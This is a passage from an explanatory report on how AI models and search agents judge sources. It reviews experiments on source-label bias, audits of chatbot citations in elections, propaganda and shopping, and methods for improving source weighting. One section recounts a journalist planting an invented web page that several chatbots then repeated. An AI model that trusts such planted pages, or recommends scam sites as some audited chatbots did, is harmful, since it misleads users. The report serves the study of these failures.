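| Site with the worse item | Site with the better item | How often the worse item won (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
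| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The label may not explain all of the gap between 68% and 2%. The team identified each agent's preferred sites from the same runs, so these were by definition the sites whose items won more often than the requirements could explain. Those items may have had clearer descriptions or other advantages that the list of requirements missed.

In one of two further experiments that isolated the label, the team hid the sites' web addresses and names, then restored them. Restoring them raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of avoided sites by 5.9. For nine of the 11 models tested, the address alone produced more than 80% of the change. Among the most common sites, the median score was +15 for those that agents preferred and −18 for those they avoided. These figures cover different groups of sites, but the smaller effect of restoring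 the labels suggests that much of the preference came from something else.

In the other experiment, the team swapped the labels in a matched pair without changing the texts. The table shows how many percentage points more often an item won when it had the preferred label.

| | Smallest effect among the 12 models | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 | 64.7 |
| Accommodation | 2.5 | 24.1 |
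| Scholarly papers | 8.8 | 21.4 |

An effect of 8.8 points means that the preferred label was chosen about 54% of the time, and an effect of 64.7 points means about 82%.

The scholarly results are the most relevant to a research agent. In shopping and accommodation, the agents don't have to judge whether a claim is true, and a shop's name may reasonably suggest something about delivery or refunds. Even with papers, the agents were choosing which ones met a request, not deciding whether the findings were correct. The result suggests that a label affects which papers an agent passes on to its user, but it doesn't show whether the label also affects which findings the agent believes.

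Agents sometimes used the label to fill a gap in the text. When a product's description gave no price, some agents justified choosing a preferred retailer by assuming it was usually cheap, which could be a sensible guess. When the team added the same suitable price to both products, the preferred retailer's share fell in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred retailer about 94% of the time, so the missing price explains very little of its preference.

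Training may create such preferences. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which one made-up retailer had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that retailer for 70% to 75% of new pairs of equally good products, up from about half before training. In the live searches too, sites whose items met the requests better tended to have higher preference scores. Agents may therefore use the label as a rule of thumb because it was often right in training. This helps when an agent can't tell which item is better, but it misleads the agent when reading would have shown the difference.

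Preferences based on source labels may not weaken as models improve. Khan et al. and Dai et al. both found stronger preferences in the larger models of a family, and Song et al. found the same in the newer Qwen and Llama models. Larger models probably encode more information about each outlet, which gives them more to base a preference on.

### Speakers who don't fit the message

A speaker's nationality is a much weaker guide to accuracy than a journal's name. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, while others attributed the statement to a language model, "a person", or a person from China,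 France or the United States.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it in all four models. Overall, it fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. But the effect depended on the subject. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement rose slightly.

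DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese speaker should support the government's position. Grok rated a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from an American, with the explanation that it didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judged each statement by whether it fit the view expected of its speaker. They also think developers may have trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects.

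This is clearly bad judgement, because a Chinese speaker's nationality doesn't make an argument about Taiwan any weaker. If anything, someone who contradicts their own government may be taking a risk, which is a reason to think they mean it. The experiment measured agreement with opinions, not belief in facts, and all four models are now old. But a research agent that reads foreign dissidents or whistleblowers could make the same mistake.

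Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that the fit between speaker and statement also affected credibility ratings by six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models rated impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, such as one about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy", attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier survey had rated the physicist higher, at 4.34 out of 7 compared with 3.69 for the spiritual leader. Each model answered both as itself and as a survey participant, and the spiritual leader scored higher in ten of the 12 comparisons.

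Guan then kept the sentence structure but replaced the spiritual terms with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence". The new statements were just as meaningless, but ten of the 12 comparisons now favoured the physicist. The statements were nonsense whoever said them, so the models seem to have rated how well the words suited the speaker. Each version had only two statements, so the experiment can't show how far the pattern extends.

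Checking whether a source fits the subject can be useful, as it was with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But in the experiments on nationality and nonsense, how well a statement fit its speaker was no evidence of whether it was right.

In a further experiment, Guan gave the models better evidence than a role: a full track record. The prompt showed 20 river forecasts by each of two villagers, Oren and Teo. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. On new river forecasts, all six models gave more credence to the better forecaster's claims, by between 15.5 and 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five of the six also trusted that villager more about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly more about spirits. Ballantyne's warning about trespassing applies even to the claim about goat pens, since predicting a river takes different knowledge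 from explaining a fever. Still, the models were clearly able to use a track record when given one.

### What models say they trust and what they choose

Asking a model which sources it trusts would be much quicker than running thousands of comparisons. *Whose Facts Win?* tested this shortcut by asking, for example, whether a named newspaper or a named person was more credible, without giving any facts to choose between. The test covered 13 models and 15 kinds of contrast, making 195 cases. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference pointed the same way as the preference in its choices but was significantly stronger. In 38, the two preferences pointed in opposite directions.

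A model can be expected to show a stronger preference when asked directly about sources, since it has nothing else to consider. Reversed preferences are more serious. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured younger people's facts over older people's, but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models' direct answers also agreed with one another more than their choices did, so those answers may reflect a common view about which sources deserve trust better than they reflect each model's own behaviour.

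Khan and colleagues found the same problem with real outlets. The match between a model's stated ranking and its choices varied widely across models and types of source. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices between articles favoured those with more. Some models also treated "established in" a year differently from the equivalent age in years. They were more consistent about the h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, and always preferred a higher score.

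A developer who wants to know how an agent treats sources therefore has to watch it choose, in conditions close to real use.

### Does preferring a label mean judging badly?

In the cases of the repeated tables and the Chinese speakers, labels or layout changed a judgement for no good reason. The other preferences are harder to assess without knowing how often each source is correct. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using 132 real news sites and taking each site's reliability from the combined expert ratings published by Lin and colleagues.

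In each trial, a model answered a numerical question, such as what Angola's ratio of pupils to teachers was in 1984. The team then showed it a figure attributed to a particular site and let it revise its answer. The site's figure was the true one multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The team paired sites and figures at random so they could separate the effect of the site's reliability from that of the figure's accuracy. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.

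The size of a model's revision had almost no correlation with the site's reliability (0.03), although a model that used reliability well would have moved further when a better site gave the figure. The correlation with the site's popularity was also tiny, but about twice as large (0.07). The questions had answers on very different scales, which could have hidden a real effect. But when the team compared sites giving the same figure, right or wrong, for the same question, each model moved further for the more reliable site in only 51% or 52% of pairs.

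The tasks differed from those in the other experiments, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the strong preferences found there. When a model chooses between two equally good texts, a very slight preference can decide the outcome. Here the model already had its own answer, and the size of its revision showed how much weight it gave the source. A civil registry and an anonymous account also differ more obviously in credibility than two news sites do. A model could follow names too readily in close choices and still fail to distinguish a reliable outlet from one that is merely famous.

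The models failed partly because they knew too little about the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before revising their answers, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' scores. The models also relied only partly on their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the size of their revisions, well below what one would expect if the ratings controlled the revisions. Guan's results with the villagers suggest that models do better when the prompt contains a source's record and they don't have to recall its reputation.

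Larger and newer models were better at recognising which figures were closer to the truth, but no better at taking a site's reliability into account. When GPT-5's first answer was right, it kept it 92% of the time when shown a false figure, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet GPT-5's correlation with site reliability was only 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible figure, while judging a site takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

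The experiment is an imperfect test of judgement because a site's reliability score describes its news reporting, which may be a poor guide to whether it has the right statistic for Angolan schools in 1984. Nobody knows how large the correlation should have been, though the right figure was probably well below 1. Even so, the sites ranged from highly rated newspapers to some of the least reliable sites, and treating them as almost equally credible is hard to defend.

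An accurate source label can also fail to improve a model's answers. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions, giving them passages that contained the correct answer. Some passages cited a respected authority and others an anonymous online post. Citing the authority raised the models' stated confidence but didn't always make their answers more accurate. Both models are long out of date, but the result shows why experimenters should record accuracy as well as confidence. If a search agent responds to a famous name in the same way, its users will get more confident reports that are no more reliable.

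## What AI search products cite in use

In most of the label experiments, researchers decided what each model could choose from. An auditor of a working product instead asks it a question, lets it search the live web and records the sources it cites, so the results reflect the search engine as well as the model. The auditor also needs a rule for telling good sources from bad ones, and some of these rules depend heavily on the venue.

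Early audits tested the simpler matter of whether AI search tools could identify the source of a text. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although a Google search for any of the extracts returned the original article in the first three results. Newer models have since replaced those tools, and later audits test whether the cited sources are credible.

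### How SourceBench scores a page

For SourceBench, Jin and colleagues put 100 questions to 12 systems in early 2026 and collected 3,996 sources. The systems were eight language models with web search, three search tools built for AI (Exa, Tavily and Gensee) and Google. The questions covered shopping, fact-checking, debates, forum queries and multi-step research. For the language models, they counted only the URLs in the final answer, and for Google they took the top five results.

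Another language model, Qwen-Plus, then gave every page all eight scores, each from 1 to 5. Four of these scores matter most here.

| Score | What earns a 5 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Claims cite government, university or scientific sources | Plausible claims with no evidence or links |
| Author | A named author with credentials a reader can verify | "Admin" or "Team" |
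| Ownership | An address, a phone number and named leaders or funders | A contact form and a vague description |
| Domain | A major news outlet or a brand more than ten years old | A blog or small business with no known reputation |

Any address ending in .gov or .edu automatically gets a 5 for its domain.

The ranking uses a weighted average in which relevance, accuracy and neutrality each count 1.5 times as much as each of the other five scores. Author, ownership and domain together make up 32% of the total, the same as accuracy and neutrality combined (16% each).

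These weights can cancel out a large difference in evidence. Suppose the neurologist's blog and the hospital's magnesium page are equal on relevance, neutrality, freshness and layout. The blog gets 5 for accuracy and author, but 3 for ownership and domain. The hospital's page gets 3 for accuracy because it names no study, 4 for author because it credits an editorial board, and 5 for ownership and domain.

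blog: 1.5 × 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 18.5

hospital: 1.5 × 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 18.5

The two pages tie, although only the blog shows any evidence.

The accuracy score also depends on more than content. A page scores higher for citing a university than for citing a newspaper, and "fringe theories" score a 2, so a well-supported challenge to the consensus could lose marks. Qwen-Plus also receives the page's address when it marks accuracy, and a famous name there might raise the score. Marking the same pages again with the addresses hidden would measure any effect.

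GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. The other ten systems scored between 78.3 and 81.8, and Google came seventh. About half of GPT-5's lead over Grok came from the scores for author, ownership and domain. GPT-5's sources also scored higher for accuracy and neutrality, but they were slightly less relevant than Google's top five results.

The differences among the other ten are too small to mean much. Two graduate students marked 45 of the pages by hand, and the model's marks differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the score. The team had used the same 45 pages to choose examples for the model's instructions, so the model may do worse on new pages. One team member is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee, which came third.

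### Good sources and wrong answers

NewsBench judges sources by venue even more than SourceBench does. In May 2026 Wilde and colleagues gave 3,135 prompts about news and politics to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search available. They used the models' APIs, so people using the ordinary apps might get different answers. About half of the prompts came from real online discussions. Experts or language models wrote the rest, including some meant to expose weaknesses.

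The source score depends only on the type of source, from primary documents to informal posts, and on whether a state controls the outlet, not on the author or the evidence on the page. The Surgisphere paper in *The Lancet* would therefore count as scholarly, while the neurologist's blog would probably count as informal. The team plans to deduct points for invented sources and for sources outside their area of competence.

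State funding alone doesn't make an outlet state-controlled under these rules, which flag RT, Xinhua and Al Jazeera but not the BBC or NPR. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the four models cited state-controlled outlets in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. But the flag doesn't show how an answer used the source. Xinhua is a sensible source for what the Chinese government says about Taiwan, but a poor one for whether those statements are true.

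A similar problem affects the best-known result. Forum AI, the company behind the benchmark, announced in *Introducing NewsBench* that an answer about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of being materially flawed. A factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet could count as a flaw. According to The Star, just under 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% of the answers were flawed only because of their slant or their sources.

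Across all the subjects, the models with the best sources were not the most accurate.

| | Source score (out of 100) | Answers with no false claim | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5 | 58.9% | 4.30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 75.4% | 3.07% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 91.1% | 0.85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.7 | 57.1% | 3.62% |

Four models are too few to show how source quality and accuracy are related in general. GPT-5.5 may also have had an advantage, because the automatic fact-checker ran partly on GPT-5.5 and could have made the same mistakes. Still, the table gives clear reason not to use a source score in place of checking the answer.

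The human experts' disagreements help explain why auditors rely on venue. The experts' agreement was 0.83 when they classified sources by type but only 0.39 when they judged whether claims were true, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of the disagreement about truth was over how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" had enough support. A venue score is easier to apply consistently, but that doesn't make it a better measure of whether a source deserves belief.

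### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

On 25 September 2026, Politico published a NewsGuard audit of how seven chatbots answered questions about the midterms. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site styled as local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the text itself named no source other than a partisan site.

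| | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so ChatGPT's figure represents 17 answers and Grok's 7. The prompts involved 12 particular sites, six on the left and six on the right, so the rate across all election questions could be much lower. NewsGuard also counted citations without testing whether the cited articles were accurate. A partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly, but its owner may have chosen which votes to mention, so readers need to know who runs it.

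Readers can't tell from the names of two sites covering Alaska's Senate race who is behind them. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet, had identified both owners in early August. An agent that read laterally could have found that report. It could also have found that The Alaska Independent's web address was registered only on 30 May.

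NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It offers its data as a safeguard for AI models and sells a browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It has also launched a chatbot that answers from some 12,000 sites it rates as reliable, so it competes with the products it audited. None of this makes the count wrong, and anyone can check who owns a site, but another organisation should repeat the audit with its own prompts.

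A separate test by *The Washington Post* suggests that the problem isn't confined to NewsGuard's choice of sites. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes the *Post*'s findings about the Ballot Brief, a site that one person built with AI and controls. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude relied on nonprofit voter guides at first but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round of tests, so an audit can go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

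### Why chatbots did better on foreign propaganda

A month before the Politico article, NewsGuard had helped produce a much more favourable result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots, which produced 180 chatbot answers.

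NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three conditions about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries above search results met them less often, but still most of the time. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

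NPR compared these tools with ordinary search by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often.

The comparison is lenient to both results pages and chatbots. A results page passes if nine links repeat the lie and one corrects it, although a hurried reader might never open the link with the correction. A chatbot's answer is not counted as a complete failure if it repeats the lie for five paragraphs and then expresses doubt. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.

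NPR's propaganda test and NewsGuard's election audit measured different things, so both results can be right. NPR scored whether an answer rejected a known falsehood, and an answer could pass while citing Russian state media to show where the story came from. NewsGuard scored which sites appeared and whether the answer disclosed their politics, so an accurate answer could do badly. NPR also found that AI answers and search engines linked to state-run or state-aligned media at largely similar rates, so the chatbots' better results probably came more from how they used their sources than from which ones they found.

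The chatbots also had more help identifying the propaganda. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every false story, and chatbots could probably find published evidence against many of them. Several organisations keep public lists of state-run websites. For a question about a Senate race in Alaska, there may be no fact-check, few local reporters covering the race, and a partisan site too new to be on any list.

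*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study, supports this explanation. It found little evidence that Russia had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web with articles. Chatbots could cite Kremlin-linked sites because credible sources had written little on the subject, a gap that researchers call a data void. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack also found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

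AI search products can still repeat foreign propaganda. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video falsely accused a Senate candidate of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Fact-checkers have little time to correct a new falsehood, so results from months-old stories may understate the problem in the last days of a campaign.

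### Fake shops and a fake magazine report

A product can also trust a page because it mistakes the page for something else. One of NPR's questions concerned a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

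In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Better outlet ratings wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent would look up an accurate rating for the wrong publication.

Shoppers face the same risk, with more immediate consequences. In November 2026 the company Podqi published a test of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products or what their regional websites were. The sample was 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Podqi counted the answers that showed a risky site, meaning one that impersonated a real shop, posed as a shop that had closed, or sold counterfeits.

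Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned the user. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

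Small brands and questions about regional websites caused the most trouble. A shop's website is a good source for the shop's address only if the shop owns the site. An agent will find many pages that link to a famous brand's real site, but an imitation of a small brand's site may be among the few results that mention the brand. A plausible URL containing the brand's name may then be enough to mislead the agent.

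### The hot dog champion

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes making chatbots repeat a claim he had invented. In February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing a page on his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship that never took place. "Every word is a lie", he wrote (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded*, 2026). According to Newser, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were confidently repeating the claim within a day, but Claude was not.

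Checking the author wouldn't have exposed the lie, because Germain really is a technology journalist at a respected broadcaster and the page was on a site he controls. An agent had better reasons to doubt the page: no editor would have checked it, Germain was praising himself, and it offered no evidence that the championship had happened.

In *Synthetic Web* and *DRNoise*, a false page competed with true ones, and an agent that read enough could find the right answer. Here no other page discussed the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on it. Nothing corroborated or contradicted the claim, so an agent that looked only for contradictions would have found nothing wrong.

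The absence of other pages was evidence against the claim, because a real international championship should leave some trace, such as a results page or a local news story. Suppose a real championship leaves a trace 90% of the time and an invented one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for finding no trace is then 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. An agent that gave the claim a 50% chance after reading Germain's page should lower that to about 10%. Finding no trace would be very weak evidence against an event that normally goes unreported, such as a contest between friends.

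Once people wrote about the hoax, agents could find those accounts as well as the false page. On 25 February an anonymous commenter on Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, posted an answer from Grok that described the page as "deliberately fake". One pasted answer from a different chatbot is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the original problem was a data void. Someone who invented a small company's safety record wouldn't confess to it on the BBC, so the false page might remain the only one on the subject.

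### Why a product cited a source

A citation shows which page a product linked to, but not why. Claude may have retrieved Germain's page and rated it unreliable, or its search engine may never have returned the page. Only the first would be evidence of how well Claude judges sources, and we can't tell from its answer alone which happened.

The same uncertainty affects the political results. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers in NewsGuard's election audit and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could reflect a political preference in the models, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which nearly 99% of the sources chatbots cited were "Generally Credible" by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix also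 leaned left. The researchers left open whether the cause was the models, their search systems or the material available online.

The Stanford figure also shows how strongly an audit's results depend on the questions asked. The chatbots were checking claims that PolitiFact had already investigated, so a credible page existed on each subject. When similar products were asked about local races in the midterms, they cited partisan sites in nearly half of their answers. Neither figure measures how well a product chooses sources in general.

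Jin and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the search engine by giving two DeepSeek models the same pair of search tools. The sources used by the model without extended reasoning scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee, while those used by the reasoning model scored 75.8 with Tavily and 74.1 with Gensee. So the search tool can change citation quality even when the model stays the same, and which tool does better can depend on the model.

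Sometimes the answer doesn't reveal where a claim came from. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. Google replied that an overview can draw on several pages and further searches that the user doesn't see.

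To judge an agent's choice of sources, an auditor needs to see the pages it received as well as the ones it cited. If an agent received ten pages about Alaska's Senate race and eight came from established newspapers, citing The Alaska Independent alone was a poor choice. If all ten came from partisan sites, the agent had no better page to cite, but it could have searched again or told the user who ran the sites.

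## Methods for making agents weigh sources better

An agent that finds only partisan pages about Alaska's Senate race needs a better search. When an agent finds good pages but still relies on a bad one, developers can try to improve its judgement by changing its instructions or training, estimating how accurate each source is, or changing what the agent sees.

### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the prompt. Anthropic did this with its research system, according to a passage the developer Simon Willison quoted from the company's June 2025 account of building it. Human testers noticed that early agents "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms", sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in searches, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts helped, though the passage gives no figures for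 the improvement. Because the better sources included personal blogs, a rule to prefer official sites would have missed some of them.

In experiments, telling a model what to look at has mostly worked better than telling it what to ignore. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet, the models' choices barely changed, and some moved further towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. But when they told GPT-4.1-Nano to concentrate on price while choosing between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest offer much more often. Song and colleagues tested how five models chose between retailers. Telling the models that a web address had no relation to a product's price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the retailer they usually avoided was cheap reduced the preferred retailer's share in all five, by 7.4 to 22.5 percentage points.

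| Instruction | What the team measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on price (GPT-4.1-Nano) | Chose the cheapest seller | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Concentrate on delivery time (GPT-4.1-Nano) | Chose the fastest seller | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| The address says nothing about price (Qwen3.5-27B) | Chose the preferred retailer | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| The other retailer is usually cheap (Qwen3.5-27B) | Chose the preferred retailer | 96.4% | 73.9% |
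| Verify the evidence (GPT-5.4) | Gave the planted false answer | 84.0% | 69.1% |
| Check summaries against records (GPT-5.4) | Gave the planted false answer | 84.0% | 19.8% |

The instruction about the cheap retailer replaces one bias with another, and a developer can write it only after finding out which retailer the model avoids. The last two rows come from *DRNoise*, in which one false summary conflicts with true records. The instruction in the bottom row works so well partly because it describes that trap.

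*Whose Facts Win?* reports a prompt that told models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and not let simple repetition influence the choice. The prompt weakened the effect of one account's repeated table more than the effect of two accounts agreeing, which is sensible because two accounts may be real corroboration. But in most cases it didn't restore the models' original ranking of sources.

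A prompt that only asks for credible sources also leaves the agent to decide what "credible" means. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet, and in some runs asked them to pay special attention to long-term growth. In the reports that named a stronger company on growth, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and chose Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent looked at the pace of growth and chose Alphabet. The study didn't cover credibility, but agents could easily differ similarly over "credible", with one looking for official sources and another for well-documented ones. A safer prompt names the check, such as opening the study that a page cites and confirming the number of patients.

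### Training

Training can change a habit that instructions leave in place. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the researchers retrained Gemma-3-4B so that seeing a table twice would affect it no more than seeing it once. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and penalised the trained one for departing from the copy's answers:

penalty = 0.2 × (difference when neither model sees a repeat) + 0.8 × (difference when only the trained model sees a repeat)

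The smaller term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the larger one trains it to answer as if the repeat weren't there. The training examples used only newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts, so the model couldn't rely on memorising which sources to trust.

The researchers tested the retrained model with a prompt that asked it to consider credibility, so the results reflect both the retraining and the prompt. Repeating a table with no named source shifted the original model's preference away from a government table by 45.9 points, compared with 9.6 points in the retrained model, a reduction of 79.2%. When nothing was repeated, the retrained model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government table (21.5 points, down from 29.6). When the opposing table came from a social media account, the effect of repetition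 fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

This method trains a model to match the original model's answers, so it can make the model consistent but can't correct a poor preference. Gemma-3-4B probably gave government sources too little weight to begin with, and training and the prompt together raised its preference for them over social media users only from 3.4 to 9.1 points. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which software could have deleted. Copies on the web are often reworded, and *Whose Facts Win?* leaves open whether the training would work on those.

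Song and colleagues changed the models' preferences through training. They repeated their experiment with Amazon in place of the made-up retailer, and varied how often the better product carried the Amazon label in 5,000 training pairs. They then tested the models on pairs of equally good products, one labelled Amazon and the other labelled eBay, Etsy or AliExpress.

| Better product labelled Amazon in training | Chose Amazon between equal products |
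|---|---|
| No such training | 53.7% to 62.7% |
| 50% of pairs | 49.7% to 51.9% |
| 80% of pairs | 78.0% to 82.5% |
| 20% of pairs | 17.7% to 25.3% |

Training on a balanced mix removed the preference, and training on a reversed mix flipped it. A balanced mix is reasonable for shopping, where the page may give everything the buyer asked about. It would be a bad way to train a model for news, because it teaches the model that the source label carries no information. If Reuters and a hoax site published equally fluent but contradictory reports, a model with no source preference could only guess which to believe.

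After training, the models chose Amazon about as often as its label had marked the better product in the training examples. A developer might therefore be able to teach a model how much to trust each outlet by training it on real disagreements in which each outlet is right as often as usual. Song and colleagues didn't test this, and the developer would need to know how often each outlet is right.

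### Estimating reliability from agreement

If those figures were known, an agent could combine conflicting answers with a weighted vote. For a question with two possible answers, a source that is right with probability *r* gets this weight, using the natural logarithm:

weight = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

Adding these weights is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. A source with reliability 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with 0.7 has 0.85, and one with 0.5 has 0. In the table, one source with reliability 0.9 gives answer A, several with 0.7 give answer B, and both answers start out equally likely.

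| Sources for B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 2.20 | 1.69 | 62% |
| Three independent sources | 2.20 | 2.54 | 41% |
| One source and two copies of it | 2.20 | 0.85 | 79% |

An agent that mistakes the copies for independent sources will put the probability of A at 41% when it should be 79%, and will choose the wrong answer.

A source's weight also depends on the number of possible answers. If there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, the weight becomes ln(*nr* / (1 − *r*)). With ten wrong answers, the strong source has a weight of 4.50 and each weaker one 3.15, so two weaker sources that agree now outweigh the strong one by 6.30 to 4.50. Their agreement counts for more because independent sources seldom make the same mistake by chance when many mistakes are possible. This advantage shrinks if one wrong answer is a popular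 myth.

In 2015 a team at Google tried to estimate reliability for a large part of the web without asking anyone to rate it. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, used software to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as people's nationalities, from web pages. The basic method repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. Use each source's estimated reliability, which starts at 0.8, to calculate how likely each stated fact is to be true.
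2. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of the facts it states.

Errors by the extraction software were far more common than errors on the pages, so the team had to estimate the two separately. In their worked example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of each nationality from these pages, an apparent tie. A search agent that kept its own record of outlets' errors would have the same problem. Seo and colleagues found that agents often distort the pages they cite, so an agent could easily record its own misreading as an outlet's error.

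The estimates had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated reliability. The team also checked 100 sites with reliability scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, though only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. So the method could find accurate sites that few people link to, which isn't possible when judging outlets by fame. But it scored sites only on facts that fit a simple template, so a site that scores well for accurate birthplaces may still be wrong about vaccines.

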